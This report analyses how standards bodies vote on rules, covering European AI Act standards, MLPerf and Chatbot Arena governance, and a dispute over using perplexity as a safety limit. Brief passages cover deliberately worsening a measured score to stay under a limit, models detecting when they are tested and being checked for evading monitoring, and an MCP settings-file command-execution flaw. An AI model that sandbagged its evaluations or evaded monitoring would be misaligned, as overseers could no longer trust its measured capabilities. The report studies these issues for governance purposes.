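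A board that can cancel ballots for violating the spirit of the rules can misuse that authority to cancel ballots it dislikes, and almost every losing side believes that the winners cheated. The jury in Carlon's case found that the company had received a full and effective appeal and also that Allied had subverted the process. Both findings can be true if the appeal was fair but the rules were bad, though Allied's lawyer called the subversion finding "quaint". Letting an outside panel order a second ballot with a corrected list of voters would be safer than letting the board decide the substance.

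### What antitrust law can and can't do

Allied was liable under antitrust law for conduct that NFPA's appeal process had excused. Its damages of $3.8 million were tripled to $11.4 million before legal fees, roughly a hundred times what it had spent on its recruits. A company that expects to pay that much has good reason to send fewer people. Since the Hydrolevel decision, standards bodies have also had a reason to watch their committees. In 2004, Congress limited liability to single damages for bodies that follow fair procedures and notify the authorities of their work. Members who abuse the process can still face triple damages.

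The law allows a lot of honest advocacy. In the appeals case, the US government argued in the FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* that presenting accurate technical information about a rival product's dangers would generally be lawful. Carlon's lawyer agreed, and told the justices that competitors could even publish such evidence together. So AI developers don't need to stay silent about a rival's unsafe model, but they should be careful about buying votes to exclude it.

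Lawsuits are slow, however. Carlon lost the vote in May 1980 and won in the Supreme Court eight years later, four years after its product had entered the code. Hydrolevel was bankrupt by the time it won. Also, antitrust law mainly protects competition, so it is most useful when a company captures a vote to keep a rival out. If AI developers packed a ballot to reduce a hacking test from ten attempts to one, every developer might save money and none would lose a sale. The government could still investigate an agreement among competitors to weaken a test. But if a criminal later used one of the developers' models to attack a hospital, the hospital would find it hard to sue under a law that compensates businesses for lost competition.

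## What has Europe's vote on AI standards shown about speed and fairness?

The European Union has tied part of its AI law to standards that private bodies write and national delegates vote on. The first of them took legal effect in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set. Companies have no vote, but a campaign group has complained that a few large companies dominate the drafting.

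### Why the law relies on private standards

Since 1985, the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it asks a recognised standards body for a standard, checks the finished text against the law and, if the text is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow this "harmonised standard" gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the law it covers.

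For example, the AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and Article 17 requires the company that sells it to have a quality management system. The company can follow the harmonised standard on quality management and rely on the presumption. It can instead design its own system and convince the authorities that it is good enough. The standard is voluntary, but ignoring it is likely to cost more and leaves the company less sure that its system will be accepted.

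A ballot on a harmonised standard is close to a vote on legislation. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard it finds inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere in the technical drafting.

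The system doesn't yet cover the most capable models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini. Their developers can follow a code of practice, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

### One delegation per country

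The Commission sent its request for high-risk AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members come from 34 countries, 29 of them in the European Economic Area (EEA). The other five are Britain, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 the two bodies set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in which each country has one delegation. Working groups of experts, most of them appointed by national bodies, write the drafts.

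CEN-CENELEC's regulations (2026) provide for two ballots. The first, called the Enquiry, lasts 12 weeks and combines public comment with a vote. In the second, the Formal Vote, members have eight weeks to approve or reject a fixed text, or abstain. A draft has to pass two tests in each ballot, and abstentions don't count in either.

| | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in favour | At least 55% of those voting | More than half of those voting |
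| Weight in favour | At least 65% of the population of the countries voting | At least 71% of the weighted votes |
| Germany's weight | 83.5 million people | 29 votes |
| Malta's weight | 0.6 million people | 3 votes |

CENELEC's voting weights are fairly close to Penrose's square-root rule. Germany has about 145 times Malta's population, so the rule would give it 12 times Malta's votes, and it has just under ten times as many. CEN's population test favours large countries much more, though its other test protects small ones.

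When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for the EEA members alone. If the EEA members approve the draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves it, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* provides for a discussion in the committee and then in the Technical Board, which supervises the committees. If the board can't reach consensus, the EEA members decide by a weighted vote.

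Suppose the Commission has requested a standard, all 34 CEN members vote on the final text, and only Germany, France and Austria oppose it. The supporters represent 74% of the population of all 34 countries but only 64.7% of the EEA's, just short of the threshold. The 74% would be enough to pass a standard the Commission had not requested, but here the three opponents can block the text unless they give way at the Technical Board. The 14 smallest EEA members could also block it through the other test, although they have only 9% of the EEA's population.

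### Why the EU reserved these votes for national bodies

Companies have more direct power at ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. They join as members themselves, and those with higher turnover get more votes in membership ballots. EU lawmakers worried that non-European businesses and governments could use such rules to steer standards that have legal effect in Europe.

Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, only the national bodies of the EEA may decide whether to accept a request from the Commission, which projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. CEN and CENELEC applied this rule to decisions launched from 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). The regulation changed less there than it might have at a body where companies vote, but it stopped the five members outside the EEA from deciding a close ballot in favour of a draft.

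Consumer, worker and environmental groups have no vote either. They can send observers to the committee, and groups that do so can appoint experts to the working groups, where they can object to a draft while it is being written. If the committee can't reach consensus on a draft and decides by majority, it must record any sustained opposition from these groups as well as from national members.

National bodies are meant to fill this gap, because each must send a delegation that takes account of all affected interests. A consumer group can lobby its national body before a vote. But a company with offices in ten countries may be able to lobby national bodies in all ten, while most consumer groups work in only one.

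### Forty-one months for one standard

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 it updated the request and extended the deadline to August. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The first standard they completed for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, went through these stages:

| Period | Stage | Length |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to October 2024 | From the Commission's request to approval of the project | 17 months |
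| October 2024 to October 2025 | Drafting | 12 months |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | Enquiry | 3 months |
| January to June 2026 | Response to comments, then the Formal Vote | 5 months |
| June to October 2026 | Publication and legal recognition | 4 months |

The dates up to January 2026 come from adamleonsmith's timeline in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Formal Vote closed on 11 June, and Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October.

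If both ballots lasted the usual time, voting was open for 20 weeks, or about 11% of the 41 months. During 12 of those weeks, members were also collecting comments that the committee would have needed anyway. Both of the Commission's deadlines had passed before the first ballot opened, so the time spent voting can't explain why this standard missed them.

The prospect of a vote may still have slowed the drafting. CEN and CENELEC tell their experts to keep national positions in mind so that members are less likely to reject the draft later. Experts who follow this advice have to settle disputes between countries before the ballot, and that work appears in a timeline as drafting.

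Much of the delay came from the timing of the law. The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, so the experts began without a final text. After publication, they had about 42 weeks until the first deadline. The two ballots would have taken 20 of those weeks, leaving five months to finish the drafts, answer the comments and prepare the texts for publication. The extension in June 2025 was even less realistic, because a draft that had not yet gone to its Enquiry needed 20 weeks of ballots and at most 13 weeks remained before the end of August.

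The standards were also hard to write. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, they were highly complex and the first of their kind, and the committee had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Including different views and reaching consensus also took time. Broader participation probably caused some of this delay, since a committee with many newcomers is likely to work more slowly at first.

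It is harder to say how much time the experts lost to disagreements over content. Simcoe could measure the effect of commercial conflict at the IETF because its drafts and mailing lists are public. JTC 21 shares its minutes only with participants, so an outsider can't tell whether a dispute was about a difficult technical question or about companies defending their products.

EN 18286 passed its ballot, but the countries' votes don't appear to be public, so readers can't tell whether it passed easily or nearly failed the population test. By contrast, NERC's ballot sheets show how each company voted, and the CA/Browser Forum's members vote on a public mailing list.

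### The shortcut of October 2025

To speed up the work, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's request on 30 September 2025, as ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, reported in a newsletter. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through their Enquiries and the working group responsible had dealt with the comments.

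Two weeks later the boards changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the changes, which were meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard that passed its Enquiry to skip the Formal Vote.

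Under the ordinary rules, a committee may skip the Formal Vote if members approve the draft at the Enquiry and the committee accepts no technical changes. The October decision made it easier to meet the second condition, because the committee would leave any comments for the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publication.

National members would still have voted once, but a country that liked most of a draft and found one serious flaw would have had to reject the whole standard or accept the flaw until the next version. Consumer and worker groups stood to lose more, because they have no vote at that stage and their influence depends on their comments.

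Some of the people working on the standards opposed the change. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several AI standards projects wanted the usual process back, and described the members of the new drafting group as "handpicked". CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups would see each draft for final comments before its Enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

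The drafting group at least addressed the writing, which had taken a year for EN 18286, compared with 20 weeks for two ballots of the usual length. But it drew only on experts who were already active, which favoured organisations that could afford the work from the start. Skipping the Formal Vote offered less, because it could have saved EN 18286 five months at most, and the standard went to a Formal Vote anyway.

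A year after the decision, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the others were still in development. This suggests that the committee couldn't have met its deadlines just by voting less. It doesn't prove that the measures failed, because the six late drafts might have been even later without the drafting group.

### Postponing the law

The missing standards helped delay the law. Under the original AI Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Companies would have had to comply without most of the standards meant to help them. The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted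 it on 29 June (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026).

The rules for stand-alone AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices are delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The standards were only part of the reason for the delay. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) notes that several countries were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the law and the organisations to check products.

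The postponement may give companies on the committee more reason to delay. While the August 2026 date was fixed, a company had good reason to help finish the standards, because without them it would have faced the same duties with less certainty about how to meet them. Now that lawmakers have moved the date because the standards are late, a company that dislikes the duties may expect further delays to bring another postponement. The timeline of EN 18286 contains no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 will have less legal protection than the original law promised, and had no say in the standards or their timetable.

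If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications", much as NERC's board can complete a standard when its voters won't. The Ombudsman asked whether the Commission would consider doing this for AI. A credible threat to do so by a certain date would give the committee a reason to finish, whereas postponing the legal deadline removes some of the pressure. The threat works only if the Commission has enough technical staff to carry it out. The Commission told the Ombudsman that a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, but reviewing a draft takes much less expertise than writing one.

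### Changing a standard after it has passed

An amendment to a European standard goes through the same procedure as the original text, although the Technical Board may shorten the time limits in urgent cases. Ballots can therefore take up a much larger share of the time for a small amendment than for a new standard.

Suppose a harmonised standard gave an AI model one attempt at each hacking task, and researchers found that this test missed dangerous models. Drafting an amendment to allow ten attempts might take an afternoon. The Enquiry and the Formal Vote would then take 20 weeks. If legal recognition took four months, as it did for EN 18286, the whole change would take nearly nine months, with voting taking up more than half of that time. Until the Commission withdrew recognition from the old version, a developer could keep using the one-attempt test and still have the presumption of conformity.

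A national member that finds a safety or health problem requiring urgent action can use a faster route. It can propose an amendment that goes directly to an eight-week vote once the text is ready, and the whole procedure must finish within four months. If members vote no, the president or a vice-president decides with the director general what to do. The Commission would still have to recognize the change before it affected the presumption of conformity.

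When European work is slow, a country can't easily act alone through its own standards body. CEN and CENELEC members are bound by a "standstill" from the start of a European project. They may not publish a new national standard that isn't completely in line with an existing European one, or do anything else that would prejudice the European work. A member can ask the Technical Board for an exception, and the board has up to five months to answer. The standstill prevents a national body from doing what Apple did to the certificate issuers, and it keeps companies from having to follow 34 different standards. But it also lets a slow committee hold up national bodies that might have moved faster.

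### The cost of taking part

We can't learn much about who wrote a standard from how countries voted on it. An expert who attends every meeting can settle the wording of a hundred clauses before any national body votes, so the cost of attending matters a good deal.

There is little direct evidence of this cost. Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), listed the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80, though the Greek national body posted the same draft on its website. Staff time costs far more. If an expert earns €100,000 a year and spends half their time on the standard for the 41 months it took, their employer pays about €170,000, not counting travel to meetings such as the committee's four-day plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. A small company with €2 million in annual revenue would spend 2.5% of it each year on this one standard, and the Commission has asked for several.

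Some groups without a vote still took part. ETUC attended the Copenhagen meeting, and ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, had experts involved in EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC with pressing for clear requirements and describes the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers. This is some evidence that taking part without a vote can be useful, but the account comes from organisations with a stake in the standard's success and doesn't identify any clause that ANEC changed.

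### Who is in the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published research on JTC 21 in January 2025 and complained to the Ombudsman that July. It argued that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, to make consultants name their clients, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

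The committee shares participants' names only among its members, so outsiders have no public list to count from. Members are also hard to classify, because a consultant may be working for a large AI developer, a small company or no particular client, and an academic may have research funding from industry. IEEE's mobile broadband group had the same trouble with Qualcomm's consultants.

Even a perfect count of the experts who work for large companies would measure their influence over the drafting, not over the vote. If 10 of a country's 15 experts work for large companies, the country still casts a single vote, and its national body may oppose what those experts wrote. But that body will often rely on the same people for advice on how to vote.

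CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, including small companies, academics and campaign groups. They have also created a task group on inclusiveness, which runs workshops and surveys and publishes newsletters. These efforts make it easier to join, but they don't resolve the complaint about imbalance, because a committee can include every kind of organisation and still have ten company engineers for each consumer expert.

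The Commission's defence is more procedural. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work without voting, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part. But when the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said the responsible department had no documents showing them. It is hard to see how the Commission can judge whether participation is balanced without knowing who the experts work for.

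The European Ombudsman called the Observatory's concerns significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice had already found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it wanted the Commission to make the process more open. The finding doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Publishing a list of experts, their employers and the consultants' clients would let others check, and would take far less time than another round of voting.

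## How are AI evaluation protocols changed today?

The first European standard for the AI Act covers how companies manage quality and doesn't limit how many tasks a model may solve in a hacking test. Industry groups, government institutes, research projects and AI companies produce tests of that kind. Most of them don't let companies vote on changes to the tests used on their own models, but some do.

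### What makes a test different from other standards

Power companies and certificate issuers also vote on rules that bind them, but an AI evaluation protocol scores each voter, so a member can often work out before the ballot whether an amendment will raise or lower its ranking. The rules of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software run by the industry consortium MLCommons, explicitly let companies vote on matters that affect their own results, on the grounds that their competitors sit on the same committee.

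Another difficulty is that test questions need to stay secret. ISO sends every voter the full text of a draft, but a body that did this with test questions would spoil the test, because developers could train their models on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such training can help, using data from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. A standards body can let members vote on the method and show the questions only to a few trusted people, but members must then rely on those people's judgment of the questions. MLPerf withholds something smaller, the random numbers that generate the workload in its tests of running finished models, until a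 week before results are due.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, when the test was published in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. Near that limit, two good models' scores may differ by less than the share of faulty questions, and correcting the questions could change their ranking.

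MMLU stayed useful for several years, but newer tests can become too easy within months. The research group METR described the problem in the title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Adding a new test to MLPerf takes about 28 weeks. If a new hacking test took that long to approve, the models it was meant to rank might solve nearly all of it in the first round.

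### How one extra attempt reverses a ranking

In a hypothetical hacking test with 100 tasks, Model X always solves the same 50 and never solves the others. Model Y has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. If the protocol allows one attempt per task, X solves 50 tasks and Y solves 30 on average. If it allows two, Y has a 49% chance of failing a task both times, so it solves 51 on average and overtakes X.

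| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 30% |
| Two attempts, one success is enough | 50% | 51% |
| Ten attempts, one success is enough | 50% | 97% |
| Two attempts, both must succeed | 50% | 9% |

The right rule depends on what the test is for. A criminal needs to break into a network only once, so a test of danger should count a single success. The last rule is better for a company that wants a model to check the company's defences every night, because the model must be reliable.

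How Y's developer should vote on the second attempt depends on how the score is used. If customers use it to choose the most capable model, the developer gains from the change. But if members have agreed not to release any model that solves more than half the tasks, the change stops Y from being released, and its developer would have good reason to argue that a second attempt is unscientific.

The change also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If Y scored 30% last year and 51% this year, a reader might think it had improved a great deal, although only the rule had changed. The body could retest last year's models under the new rule, but this costs money, and developers may have withdrawn some of them. It would cost less to report scores under both rules for one round before dropping the old rule.

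### Who can change a test

| Arrangement | Who decides on a change | Do the companies tested have a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons (MLPerf, AILuminate) | Working groups of members | Yes |
| Frontier-AI risk framework at INCITS | A committee under ANSI's rules | Yes, with other interests |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office, with outside experts as drafters | No |
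| Government AI institutes | The institute | No |
| Chatbot Arena and other single-owner tests | The owner | No |
| Model Context Protocol (not a test) | A small group of maintainers | No |

MLPerf has the most detailed voting rules of the six. Under the rules as of May 2024, working groups choose the tests for each round and vote only if they can't agree in one or two meetings. An advisory board must then approve each new test, although the scientific computing group may do without a board. The groups try to fill the board with people who have no results to submit. The test's code becomes final four weeks before results are due. Because members settle the test before they see the results, it is harder for them to design it to favour a particular product, though a company that knows its own hardware well can still guess which tests would suit it.

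A review committee handles disputes about the results. It aims for "grudging consensus", and if that fails, each company that submitted results has one vote, though companies under common ownership share one. A simple majority decides between two options. If there are three or more, the committee compares them in pairs, and if none beats all the others, it picks the one whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the earlier example with 23 voters, where every option lost to another, this method would choose five attempts, whose only defeat was by one vote.

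The committee can also depart from the rules, or reject a submission it considers deceptive, by a two-thirds vote of the submitters, rounded up. With four submitters, that takes three votes, so an accused company, which may vote, can block the rejection if one other submitter sides with it. These decisions set no precedent, and lasting changes must go through the normal amendment process.

Customers who rely on MLPerf's figures have no vote in the review unless they also submit results. In 2025, MLCommons' *Get Involved* listed voting rights among the benefits of full membership, which cost companies with at least 500 employees $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee. MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, a test of how chat models respond to dangerous requests. MLPerf's review rules don't apply to AILuminate, but full members may join any of the consortium's working groups. People who could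 be harmed by a chat model's bad answer have even less access to a vote there than chip buyers have at MLPerf.

The newest project is at INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that INCITS would write a framework for risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, supports the project. The announcement gives no voting rule, but ANSI accredits INCITS, so its usual requirements for balance and answering objections should apply. The framework may also leave the details of testing to others. If it only requires developers to measure hacking ability by a suitable method, members will have voted on the duty to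 test but not on details such as how many attempts a model gets.

Developers have no vote on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts chaired its drafting, and about a thousand participants could comment. Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and helping with later revisions. A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show that it complies with the law another way. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks but doesn't prescribe a fixed test, so a company can replace its hacking test without an amendment to the code. Tests can therefore keep up with the models, but two signatories can measure the same danger differently.

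Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, choose their own tests, and developers have no vote on them. Developers still have some bargaining power, because the institutes usually need their cooperation to get early access to unreleased models.

### Eight companies and two maintainers

A seat in the Agentic AI Foundation may give its holder little influence over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because the rules leave the decision to others. The foundation's board has no say over the protocol's text. A separate technical committee oversees best practice and the general technical direction, but only platinum members may appoint people to it, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the places have been full since the foundation began, so a ninth company can't buy one. The members are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic,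 Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life. Only they can propose changes to the project's governance, and the community has no procedure for removing them. Other projects that don't vote on every amendment have more ways to hold their leaders accountable. At PyTorch, a software project for building AI models, a supermajority of the core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer. At the IETF, a committee of ten contributors, chosen at random from regular attendees, appoints most of the leaders. Twenty eligible participants can start proceedings to remove a leader, who must leave if three-quarters of a similarly chosen committee agree.

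In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed commands from a settings file to the computer's operating system without checking them. An attacker who could alter the file could run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol is designed for trusted settings files and leaves the checks to application developers. One proposed fix would have let the software start only verified servers, which would have blocked every existing server it starts until the server's author added new paperwork.

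A ballot might well have produced the same result, since many voters would have owned servers that the fix broke. But the people who depended on those servers would have had a formal way to object. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused the present arrangement, and they accept that concentrated authority could help security by letting a few people push through an unpopular fix, though in this case the people with that authority kept the existing design.

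### Unequal treatment in a shared ranking

The best evidence about fairness comes from Chatbot Arena, which also has no vote on its rules. Its ranking is based on millions of votes from users judging models' answers. The operator uses these votes to estimate each model's strength, adjusting for the strength of its opponents, and also decides how to run the contest.

Singh and colleagues examined two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the operator let a few companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

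A company that tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score can gain an advantage by chance alone. If the versions are equally good and each score contains some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points, while a company that tests once gains nothing on average. The versions will usually differ in quality too, and picking the best one is ordinary product development. But the leaderboard's operator did not guarantee that the listed version was the one customers could use.

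| Group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

A developer gains data each time the Arena shows its model to a user. The share of comparisons that included a model from OpenAI or Google reached 34% on some days, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The operator had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 models as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

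Most of the study's researchers have a stake in it. Many work for Cohere, which had entered several open-weight models, and they began investigating after noticing in November 2024 that users rarely saw one of its models. The study discloses this, and much of its evidence consists of counts that others can check. The training experiment needs more caution because it shows how much Arena data can raise a score on Arena-like questions, but not how much of the data Google or OpenAI used in training.

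In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator LMArena, now called Arena, thanked the researchers and promised improvements but disputed some of the claims. Arena explained the unequal exposure by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer good answers, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models. This reasonably explains some of the gap in data, but not why some companies could test in private and hide the scores they disliked. The policy may also reinforce itself, because a highly ranked model collects more data, which its developer can use to rank higher still.

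Singh and colleagues recommended five changes: publish every score permanently, limit private versions (to three at a time, for example), retire the same share of each type of model, choose opponents to reduce uncertainty instead of favouring large providers, and list every model removed. The operator has since tightened some rules. In September 2025, LMArena began recording every change of method in a public log. Under the April 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of an unreleased model as preliminary. The developer must publicly promise to make the model available within two weeks of the score's release. It must also give Arena access for at least 30 days or lose its place.

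These conditions make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use. But they apply to the version a developer enters publicly, so they don't remove the advantage of trying 26 others first. Developers can learn about a change of method from the log, but the log doesn't give them any power to stop it.

Giving each of the 42 providers one vote might have prevented the unequal treatment, since the few that benefited from private testing could easily have been outvoted if the others had known about it. If votes had instead been weighted by each provider's share of the data, Google and OpenAI would together have held 39.6%, enough to block any change under a two-thirds rule. Disclosure mattered more than either voting method, because a small developer could hardly have proposed a limit on a practice it hadn't heard of.

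### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, two of the largest AI developers argued over which measure to use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which large AI models first learn to do in a stage called pretraining. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower figure is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

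In OpenAI's own results, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have better ways to understand and monitor what their models do.

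Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the figures. The last two columns below add two invented limits, a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum capability score of 140.

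| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score | Under the loss limit | Under the score limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 and lets through o3, which is more capable. If four rival companies each owned one of these models and voted on which limit to adopt, the owners of o1 and o3 would have a commercial reason to choose loss, and the owner of GPT-4.5 would have one to choose the capability score. Each could support its choice with a credible technical argument. The two measures also diverge for Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

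Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Secret test questions help less against this than against ordinary cheating. They stop a developer from learning the answers in advance, but a developer trying to stay under a limit wants a bad score and can get one without seeing the questions.

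Third, a limit on pretraining alone might push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that badly designed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger models also showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest of four models to 2.67 for the largest. But Kaplan admits these results are hard to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

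Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less on the technical question than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already listed several weaknesses of perplexity, including that companies use different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and he proposed using other measurements as well. Kaplan would still track loss but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability figures are strong evidence against using loss alone, but they don't show how much weight it should have in a combination.

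The role of commercial interests is harder to judge. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors, so the proposal had a drawback for the company. Kaplan's preference for measuring AI's role in research predates the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed it in September, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan is therefore less likely to have chosen the measure just to answer OpenAI.

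Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each argued from a measure it controls. OpenAI's test data come from its own internal code, while the capability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from Anthropic's version of the index. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's data, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could make this comparison because OpenAI gave permission and both companies split text into pieces in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case and suggested that other companies would need new test data and a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text.

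A company may not benefit from a test that uses its own data. OpenAI's models, for example, could be unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code, which would help them in a ranking but make them reach a shared limit sooner. A company therefore can't tell whether it wants an easy or a difficult test until it knows how the score will be used. It would help if a standards body decided how a measure will be used before asking members to vote on it.

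Nobody has held a vote on perplexity. Pachocki asked developers to commit to common limits, but The Vanguard USA noted that neither the proposal nor early coverage mentioned another developer that had agreed. Microsoft supported publishing data, which is a smaller step than accepting a limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to require testing and audits because voluntary measures won't bind everyone, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning takes up the question, its members will already know most of the scores, whereas MLPerf's members settle their tests before the results come in.

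### Little evidence on the voting rules themselves

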